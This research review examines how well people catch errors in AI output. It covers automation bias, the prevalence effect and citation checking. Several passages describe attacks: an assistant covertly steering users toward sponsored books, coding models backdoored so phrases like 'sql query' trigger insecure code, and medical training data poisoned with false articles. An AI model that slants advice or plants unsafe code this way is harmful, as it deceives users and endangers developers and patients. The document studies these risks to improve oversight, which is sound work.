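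The main obstacle here was noticing any problem at all. Of the persuasive assistant's users, 22.3% reported bias, and they named the favoured books with 80.1% accuracy, so overall detection accuracy was 17.9% (22.3% × 80.1%). The same calculation for the search engine implies that about 12% of its users reported bias. They named the favoured books with 24.4% accuracy, which is close to chance, so many were probably guessing. If such guesses are common, HAT-Lab's 8.6% may include very little real detection.

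In another condition, the researchers warned people about the promotion and put "Sponsored" labels on the books. 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly different from the 61.2% without labels. People may have decided that the advice was good anyway. A sponsored book can suit a reader, so choosing one wasn't necessarily a mistake, which limits what the experiment can show about wrong answers. Salvi and colleagues also corrupted the assistant's instructions, and none of the sources were false, so comparing the sales pitch with the publisher's description could have revealed some of the slant.

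### Poisoned coding assistants in 2023

An older experiment examined what people produced rather than what they remembered noticing. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, 12 of whom worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten used a tool that wrote code from a description, as ChatGPT does, ten used one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. All could search the web.

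The researchers had trained the model behind both tools on insecure code, so that ordinary phrases such as "sql query" triggered unsafe suggestions. The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database, and find the internet address for a domain name. The two possible flaws in the encryption code were a fixed key written into the program and a weak encryption method. The flaws in the other two tasks would let an attacker insert commands. The table gives the share of developers whose code had each flaw, with the share who got it from the poisoned suggestion in brackets.

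| Flaw | Tool that wrote code | Tool that completed lines | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Open to database commands | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Open to system commands | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The group without AI helps show whether the poisoned code-writing tool made the code worse. In the database row, nine of the ten developers using the tool accepted its unsafe code, and nine of the ten without AI wrote unsafe code themselves. The tool replaced the developers' own mistakes with the attacker's but didn't change the number of mistakes. For the fixed key, the rate was more than twice as high with the tool as without AI, so the tool probably did make that code worse.

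Some of that difference might have appeared with an unpoisoned tool too. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which about 40% of the programs that GitHub's Copilot assistant wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable. A fourth group using an unpoisoned version of the same tool would have shown how much harm the poisoning added.

The developers did check the code, but mostly by testing whether it worked. It did, because a program with a fixed key encrypts data just as well as one with a random key. That test couldn't reveal the error, just as checking a citation against an altered page can't reveal the alteration.

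Developers with the line-completing tool did better largely because most of them first searched the web and copied an example, which was often safe. The tool made no suggestion when they pasted in a complete piece of code. Several developers without AI chose a safe encryption method because the official documentation recommended it. They were looking for code that worked, not worrying about security, but they had consulted an independent source, as in a source check. One developer using the line-completing tool had already chosen a safe method but accepted the poisoned suggestion while trying to fix an unrelated error.

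Security expertise didn't reliably help. Among developers with a poisoned tool, none of the eight security specialists used a safe key, while two of the 12 others did. Most of the specialists already knew about these kinds of flaw, but said in interviews that they had concentrated on making the program work in the time available. They might have been more careful in ordinary work, with a real product and colleagues reviewing the code.

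Lack of knowledge matters as well. In a separate online survey that didn't involve AI, Oh and colleagues showed 238 people, mostly computer science students, two pieces of code and asked them to identify the vulnerable lines. 41.2% found a flaw in handling keys, 18.5% found one in encryption, and only 8.4% found both. The participants knew there was something to find, so a warning to be careful wouldn't have been enough for most of them.

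Each group had ten developers, so one person changes a percentage by ten points. The tools used a small model that supplied short snippets, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current coding agents. The researchers had poisoned the model's training rather than a document the developers could have opened.

### Clinicians who graded the answers

Medical studies of corrupted AI often include human reviewers, but their job may differ from the nurse's. Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a large public collection of training text, by adding false medical articles to it. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, and standard tests did not identify the poisoned models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field,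 reports that harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%.

In a study like this, reviewers grade text for harm without knowing which model wrote it, which keeps their opinion of a model from affecting the grades. The grades don't measure how often a doctor who relied on a poisoned model would notice an error, because graders are specifically looking for harm. The 91.9% detection rate that NYU Langone reports is for an automated screen, not human reviewers. The screen compares a model's statements with a database of medical relationships, and about one in five of its flags was wrong, going by the 81.3% precision given in the review.

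In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers assessed answers from models that had received medical misinformation. They judged 34 of 89 answers (38.2%) to be wrong, influenced by the misinformation and capable of serious harm. This is good evidence that errors of this kind can hurt patients. The reviewers agreed very closely on which answers were wrong, but they could see the correct answer and the planted misinformation, so their judgments don't show how often clinicians would spot such errors unaided.

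### A clean test of inherited errors

A clean test would change the source and keep everything else the same. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) have already made suitable material in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*. They wrote 500 hospital cases, which physicians validated, and paired each case with a real guideline excerpt and a copy of that excerpt altered in one place. When 21 language models had to choose between the two versions, they picked the altered one 40.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the most dangerous changes, such as wrong doses and missing warnings, the models did worse than chance, with failure rates of 54.2% to 61.7%.

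A test of human reviewers could use these pairs, but each person should see only one version. Putting them side by side shows the reviewer where to look, and a nurse at work doesn't have an intact copy next to the altered one. With the nurse's drug as the example, the researchers would need at least three conditions:

| Cited page | AI's answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mg | 15 mg | False alarms |
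| 15 mg | 45 mg | Catch rate for introduced errors |
| 45 mg | 45 mg | Catch rate for inherited errors |

The second and third conditions look identical until the reviewer opens the page, so people who never open it should do equally well in both, apart from chance. If the catch rate is lower in the third condition, the difference must come from people who opened the page and found that it agreed with the answer. None of the experiments so far allows this comparison.

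The wrong answers would need to be word for word the same in both conditions, with no hidden instructions to the model. The simplest way to ensure this is to write the answers in advance. Participants would then review fixed answers instead of chatting with a live system, which is less realistic but guarantees that everyone sees the same error.

Participants would also need a way to find the correct answer, such as a second guideline or a colleague to call. Without one, researchers couldn't tell from a low catch rate how carefully people check. The researchers could log who opened the cited page, who consulted the second guideline and what each person decided, to see at which step the checking failed.

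Reviewers should make their decision before being asked whether they noticed anything unusual, because the question could alert them to a problem. Those who reject an answer should give a reason, so that the researchers can separate real catches from lucky guesses. Most of the answers should be correct, as they would be at work, and one group should do the job without AI. If a third of the nurses in that group also wrote 45 mg, perhaps because they remembered an old guideline, the researchers couldn't attribute every wrong dose in the other groups to the altered page.

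Studies should recruit many people who do this work. If each person judges one wrong answer, researchers need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between catch rates of 10% and 20% at the usual significance level. HAT-Lab reports 60 people in each group given one of its two stronger warnings.

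## How much does reliance on AI make reviewers miss errors?

Wrong advice from a computer can make skilled people much less accurate. In one experiment, radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when an AI suggestion was right, but only 20% to 46%, depending on their experience, when it was wrong. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1990s, first in aviation and later in medicine, but nearly all of their experiments use advice that conflicts with something the reviewer can see, such as a gauge or a scan. When an AI repeats an error from a corrupted source, its answer matches the page the reviewer would check, so these results probably understate how often reviewers would miss such errors.

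### Automation bias in the cockpit

As flight computers took over navigation and fault detection, pilots began to make new kinds of mistake. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios where they could make these mistakes. The researchers attribute such mistakes to automation bias, in which people use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of watching and checking for themselves.

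The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when the nurse gives 45 mg because the assistant said so. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't report it, as when the assistant leaves out a warning about kidney disease and the nurse never looks for one.

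Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, compared people doing the same job with and without an automated aid. In a simulated flight, 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

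They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the students without an aid missed 0.18. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none. Even so, the aid improved their overall performance:

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
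| 12 events where the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row is the difference between the other two. People gave about 11 more correct responses where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. At those rates, and if people had relied on it just as much, its benefit would have disappeared once it failed on about one event in five. An employer who looked only at the bottom row would see an improvement and might not notice that people were missing half of the aid's failures.

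Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not appeared. That is a reason to distrust reviewers' accounts of what they checked, including the answers HAT-Lab's participants gave after their tasks.

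### Why people stop checking

Workload is one reason. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for people's attention. Skitka's students were in that position because the joystick task never stopped, and so is a nurse with six patients.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. This suggests that reviewers are more likely to miss errors the AI inherits from its sources, because checking whether a source is correct takes much more work than checking whether the answer matches it.

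The more accurate an AI has been, the less worthwhile checking its answers seems. If a check takes two minutes and one answer in 20 is wrong, a reviewer who checks everything spends 40 minutes for each error found. If one in 200 is wrong, it takes nearly seven hours. Skipping some checks can therefore be sensible. A visible failure can quickly make reviewers more careful, but an unnoticed error inherited from a corrupted source looks like another success and adds to the AI's reputation.

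People who distrust an aid don't always check it, though. The students in Skitka's study underestimated how often the aid's instructions were correct (they thought about 82% of the time, when it was 94%), but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong automated instruction) but not errors of omission (missing a problem the system didn't flag). A plausible explanation is that training can teach people to question the instructions they receive, but doesn't help when the system gives them no instruction.

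### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even without an AI. In experiments on this "prevalence effect", people search a series of crowded images for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. When few of the images contain a target, people miss a larger share of the targets, even though each one is just as visible. People who seldom find a target tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one.

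Signal detection theory shows how large the second tendency could be. Imagine a reviewer with a fixed ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, d′ = 2, who wants to be correct as often as possible. If a proportion p of the answers is wrong, the best threshold is c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′, which gives these rates:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
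| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Real people generally shift their threshold in the same direction as the formula, but not as far. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern about radiology. If an AI sorts mammograms by risk, some reading lists will contain more cancers than usual, and radiologists may unknowingly change how readily they flag a scan.

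More reliable AI still reduces the number of errors that get past the reviewer. In the table, that number falls from 34 per 1,000 answers when 5% are wrong to nine when 1% are wrong. But the reviewer catches a much smaller share of the errors at the lower error rate.

Researchers plant many errors in experiments on experts to get enough data. Between a quarter and a half of the AI outputs in the main studies were wrong. If wrong answers are much rarer at work, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them there than in the studies, because of the prevalence effect.

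### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

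Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

Diagnostic accuracy on the flawed cases probably fell about twice as much as these averages suggest, because half of the second group's cases had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the flawed ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The others couldn't have followed advice they never read, so the drop among those who did read it may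 have been around 40 percentage points.

The control group had good AI advice rather than none, so part of the difference comes from the help the second group didn't get, not from harm caused by the errors. Separating the two requires a group without AI. An earlier trial of AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, included such a group. When the list left out the right diagnosis, physicians with the list were correct in 30.7% of cases and physicians without it in 38.6%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with only 88 answers in each group, the trial could also have missed a real effect of that size. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below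 what people achieved without AI.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps doctors diagnose rare blood diseases. Twenty-eight doctors at a Chinese hospital made diagnoses alone, then with ChatGPT's ten most likely diagnoses, and finally with its step-by-step reasoning. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the doctors' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse, and the reasoning didn't change this. The study counted "the same" and "worse" together, and a list without the right diagnosis was unlikely to improve anyone's answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the reasoning didn't help doctors recover from a wrong list than that the list misled them.

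Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or ones with design limits, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right for the exact figures, but the evidence that wrong advice does some harm is stronger, because the harm has appeared in many different tasks.

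### Radiologists with more and less experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for every scan. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

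| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference, so a hospital that monitored only ordinary cases might think its junior and senior staff were equally reliable. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists chose the right category more than twice as often as the least experienced, but were still wrong more than half the time. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more often than either of the other groups.

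These percentages may understate how often radiologists noticed a problem, because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The radiologists also never read the scans without suggestions, so it is unclear how many mistakes they would have made anyway on the 12 scans. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain all of a 60-point drop, unless those scans were extraordinarily difficult.

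*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and was 63.3% both times for very experienced readers.

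The very experienced readers seem to have ignored the false alarms completely. But there were probably only three of them, going by the 30 readings in each group, and they had to reject a mark that the AI had drawn on the scan, which is a different task from noticing something the AI has missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers spent less time looking at those cancers, so the problem began before they judged what they saw.

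### Experts who gave their own score first

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured false alarms as well as how often reviewers caught errors. They asked 12 reviewers with teaching experience to rate 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, using a five-point scale. The reviewers then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away. They told the reviewers to verify the scores rather than copy them, but didn't mention that any were false.

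The experts disagreed with the planted wrong scores 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, so they could tell correct scores from wrong ones, but not well. At these rates, if only one score in 20 were wrong, fewer than one in five of their disagreements would be with a wrong score.

The experts noticed larger errors more often. They caught 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, the largest possible error on the five-point scale. They caught excessive praise (51%) somewhat more often than excessive criticism (40%).

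The experts usually kept their own scores. They revised 21% after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues describe this as detecting an error without revising, but the experts had already scored the videos themselves, so those who thought the AI was wrong had good reason to keep their scores. Only 17% of the revisions after a planted error moved toward the false score, which is about 11 of the 312 ratings where an error was planted.

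Scoring first may have protected them. At work, the AI's answer is often the default, so a person who has doubts but does nothing lets it through.

### Doctors who kept their own judgment

Some studies of real medical cases are more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google, on the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one general cardiologist wrote an assessment with AMIE's help and another wrote one without it. Specialists who didn't know which was which found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

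The cardiologists reported hallucinations that were probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that hallucinations "are most often identified" when a cardiologist oversees the system. In one case, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that was not in the imaging report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it.

The 6.5%, which represents seven cases, isn't a catch rate, because the only hallucinations on record are the ones the cardiologists noticed. Those seven could be all of the significant hallucinations or, if there were 20, about a third of them. Still, the assisted assessments contained about half as many errors as the unassisted ones, which would be surprising if the cardiologists had often accepted serious hallucinations.

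Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors copied from AI reports in ordinary hospital work. Their chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients and wrote a referral report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. In a trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals, the researchers trained a classifier to tell whether a doctor's notes came from a consultation with a PreA report or one without. The classifier did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between the two kinds of consultation.

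This is good evidence that the doctors weren't pasting AI text into their notes, but weak evidence about whether they would have caught a mistake. The reports disagreed with the doctors' notes in only 2.8% to 5.7% of the cases compared, although many of the notes lacked the relevant section. If an AI usually suggests what the doctor would have written anyway, the notes will look much the same whether or not the doctor thought independently. The doctors spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, and the trial included no planted errors.

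Evidence from a simpler, long-used technology falls somewhere in between. Electrocardiogram machines print a diagnosis along with the trace of the heartbeat. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. Clinicians could read the trace themselves, and they apparently rejected the diagnosis in the other three-quarters.

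### When the document agrees with the AI

Participants in these studies could check the AI's advice against evidence the AI hadn't corrupted. Radiologists had the scan, Skitka's students had accurate gauges, and the cardiologists had the original reports and images. Qazi's physicians had their training and ordinary medical references. But when an AI answer inherits an error from its source, the most convenient evidence is the cited page, which contains the same error.

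In EduPanel, Dong and colleagues counted only planted errors that could be identified without knowledge from outside the video. The 44% catch rate is for errors that a careful person could find by checking the source, and it doesn't apply to errors in the source itself. One video contained a real error. Its narrator said that DNA replicates during the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when it replicates before meiosis begins. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI spotted the mistake. This is a single error, and the experts were reviewing a video rather than an AI's answer, but it suggests that a general expert can easily accept a fluent source that is wrong.

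A supporting document can mislead even a perfectly rational reviewer. Suppose the nurse correctly remembers a dose of 15 mg and thinks there is a 70% chance that the assistant's answer of 45 mg is wrong. She knows that nine in ten wrong answers are misreadings, which the cited page would expose, and that one in ten is copied from an error in the page. She opens the page and sees 45 mg. She would always see that if the answer were right, and one time in ten if it were wrong. She therefore reasonably lowers her probability that the answer is wrong from 70% to 19%, (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1), even though it is wrong.

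Automation bias could make a reviewer more likely to miss the error by discouraging her from opening a second reference. But removing the bias would not be enough to ensure she catches it, because the cited page would still appear to confirm the answer.

Expertise helps when the reviewer can judge the claim without relying on the AI or its source. The very experienced radiologists coped better with wrong suggestions from the AI because they were better at reading the scans themselves. A pharmacist who dispenses a drug every week would probably recognise that a tripled dose was wrong, even if the page listed it. But the same pharmacist might have to look up the dose of a rare drug, and could then depend on the altered page as much as anyone else.

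General technical skill is less useful. IT professionals in HAT-Lab were no better than other participants at noticing attacks. Knowing the particular fact, or enough about the subject to see that a claim can't be right, seems to matter more. A cardiologist has an advantage with a heart scan but perhaps not with a claim about tax law. Even within a field, subtle errors will often concern details that experts normally look up.

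Experts may also lose some of this advantage if they use AI routinely. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared the two periods, so something else may have changed. But if the decline was due to AI, doctors who rely on it will gradually become worse at catching its mistakes without help.

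## Do reviewers open citations, and what can a citation check reveal?

Ordinary users rarely open the sources that AI systems cite. In one month of Google searches, about 1% of visits to a page with an AI summary led to a click on a source the summary cited. People in experiments open sources more often, about a quarter of the time in one large online study. Opening them helps people catch errors that the AI introduced. But even a perfect check of an answer against its source will miss any error the AI repeated from that source, unless something else on the page looks wrong.

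### Clicks in everyday use

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the March 2025 web browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center monitor it. Google showed an AI Overview for about 18% of their searches, and people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with an overview than on pages without one (26% against 16%).

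The researchers counted only the first three sources in each overview. They also collected the overviews in April, after the searches, so some people may have seen and clicked on different sources. According to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025), Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The 1% may well be too low, but even if the researchers missed four out of every five clicks, the true rate would be only 5%.

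The 1% covers all kinds of searches, including ones people have little reason to check, such as when a shop closes, so the low rate doesn't show that people are careless. Some of the people who clicked on an ordinary result may also have been checking the answer against another source, but the browsing records don't show why they clicked.

Researchers seem to look at the evidence more as they get used to a tool. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied logs from Asta, a research assistant whose citations open a card with the supporting excerpt. The rate of clicks on this evidence rose by a relative 27% between a user's first and fourth queries, so a rate of 10%, for example, would have become 12.7%. In Asta's separate tool for finding papers, clicks on the papers fell by 24% over the same period, apparently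 because users already learned enough from the list of results.

Chatbot users can also question an answer without opening a source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. But a question such as "Are you sure?" goes back to the same assistant, which may well repeat an error it took from a corrupted source.

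Many of these users had little else to check. In 31.9% of the exchanges, the answer appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% of the answers contained a written-out web address. Some links may be missing from the saved conversations, which also don't record clicks.

### Clicks in experiments

Rates are higher in experiments, but the participants know that researchers are studying them, and their task is often to judge the answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking them. The students still usually rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

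Two larger experiments tested how citations affect people's judgment. They are Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The table compares how often people checked in each setting:

| Study | People and task | What counted as a check | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
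| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 adults, everyday Google searches | Clicking on one of the first three cited sources | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 adults, rating answers to their own questions | Hovering over a citation to see its web address | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students, judging accuracy | Clicking on a reference | At most about 12% |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | 308 adults, answering hard questions | Clicking on at least one link | 25.8% of tasks |
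| Kim and colleagues, interviews | 16 adults, thinking aloud on a video call | Checking the sources | 63.8% of tasks with sources |

These studies measured different things, so the exact differences between their rates mean little. Still, the rate was highest when a researcher was on the call and lowest when people were searching the web. A nurse checking a dose has more at stake than most people using Google but less time than an interview participant, so none of these figures is a good estimate for her.

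People also vary widely in how often they open links. In the online experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, while 45 opened at least one link in each of the four tasks that offered them. If an employer's reviewers have an average opening rate of 25%, a few of them might check nearly everything while many check nothing.

### Real and random citations

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people asked a GPT-4 chatbot any ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. For some people shown citations, they replaced the real links with links from earlier participants' questions, so that an answer about the moon might cite a page about car insurance. The real links were the top Google results for the finished answer, so the chatbot hadn't used them to write it.

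Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression that controlled for demographics, real citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random citations raised it by 0.27 points less. That leaves an increase of about 0.13 points for random citations, which could easily be due to chance with groups of this size, although Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increased trust. Their analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are. The experiment is reasonable evidence that citations increase trust but weak evidence that random ones do.

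The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is also hard to explain. People saw the web address only if they hovered over the citation, and they did that for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Most people with random citations therefore couldn't have known that the links were irrelevant. To produce the whole penalty, those few checks would have had to lower trust in the checked answers by nearly three points. Checked answers with random citations had an average rating of 7.55, only about half a point below the level for real citations. Unless many people saw the addresses without the website recording it, much of the penalty probably reflects other differences between the groups.

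Of the people who saw citations, 83 (42.1%) checked at least one. More people checked when they were shown five citations (59 of 101) than when they were shown one (24 of 96).

People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but this doesn't prove that checking reduced their trust, because the researchers randomised the citations, not the checking. People who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it, and a strange answer could cause both the doubt and the check. The theory behind the study also holds that people monitor what they don't trust, and the researchers' regression used trust to predict checking.

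Participants rated each answer only once, so we can't compare ratings of the same answer before and after a check. Their trust in the next few answers didn't fall after a check, even when the citation was random. To find out whether checking lowers trust, researchers would need to tell a random half of the participants to open the citations.

### Explanations, sources and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured people's decisions and their trust in the answers. Their 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers. In each set of four, one answer had only an explanation, one had only three clickable sources, one had both and one had neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves.

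With only two possible answers, anyone who rejected a wrong answer from Theta gave the right one. The catch rates and false-alarm rates were:

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources only | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Sources alone helped people catch more wrong answers and reject fewer right ones. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. People who had both sources and explanations caught wrong answers at close to the same rate as people who had neither, but they rejected fewer right answers.

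Even with sources alone, people could hardly tell wrong answers from right ones (d′ of about 0.15). With neither, they rejected right answers more often than wrong ones (d′ of about −0.33). The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. People with relevant knowledge would probably have done better.

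People who opened a source still missed most of Theta's errors. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The links were real and relevant, and the pages seemed mostly accurate, but people may not have found the relevant sentence or may have opened the least useful of the three links. They clicked for 25% of the wrong answers, so they both opened a source and rejected the error in only about 9% of cases. Some of those people would have rejected it without clicking.

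All of these were introduced errors, because the sources tended to contradict Theta's wrong answers. If the researchers had altered the pages to agree with Theta, clicking would probably not have helped, and people who clicked might have done worse than those who didn't.

### Doubting, checking and relying

An experiment that records only whether people followed the AI can't show why they did. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to AI systems that answer on an organisation's behalf, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's assistant. They separate three things that studies often run together:

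- Scepticism: recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking.
- Verification: checking the answer against another source, which a person can attempt without finding the error.
- Reliance: letting the answer affect a decision.

All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' summary table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. They also found few studies of these advisors in real use. Most of the evidence comes from similar tasks, such as quizzes and product searches.

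The distinction is useful for inherited errors because a person can doubt an answer, check it and then rely on it, as the nurse might after opening the altered guideline. A study that recorded only the dose she gave would group her with a nurse who never questioned it. More scepticism would help that other nurse start checking, but the nurse who opened the guideline needs a different source to check.

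The review describes a dispute in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. A tribunal held the airline responsible. Comparing the chatbot's answer with that page would have revealed the error without any outside source.

### How often citations support their claims

People who check citations find many errors. Invented links are now much less common than real pages that don't support the sentences citing them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that only 1% to 2% of citations from AI agents that search the web were hallucinated.

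In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models from five companies and evaluated 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of cases, the citing sentence misrepresented its source, usually by making a claim that the page didn't contain. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model. An AI judge scored the citations and agreed well with human annotators on a sample. The researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited pages, so the figures leave out many of the links a reader might click.

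A reader who opens one citation at random would usually miss these errors. For one of Anthropic's models, only 13.1% of citations misrepresented their source, but its responses averaged nearly 13 citations, and 62.9% of responses contained at least one such error.

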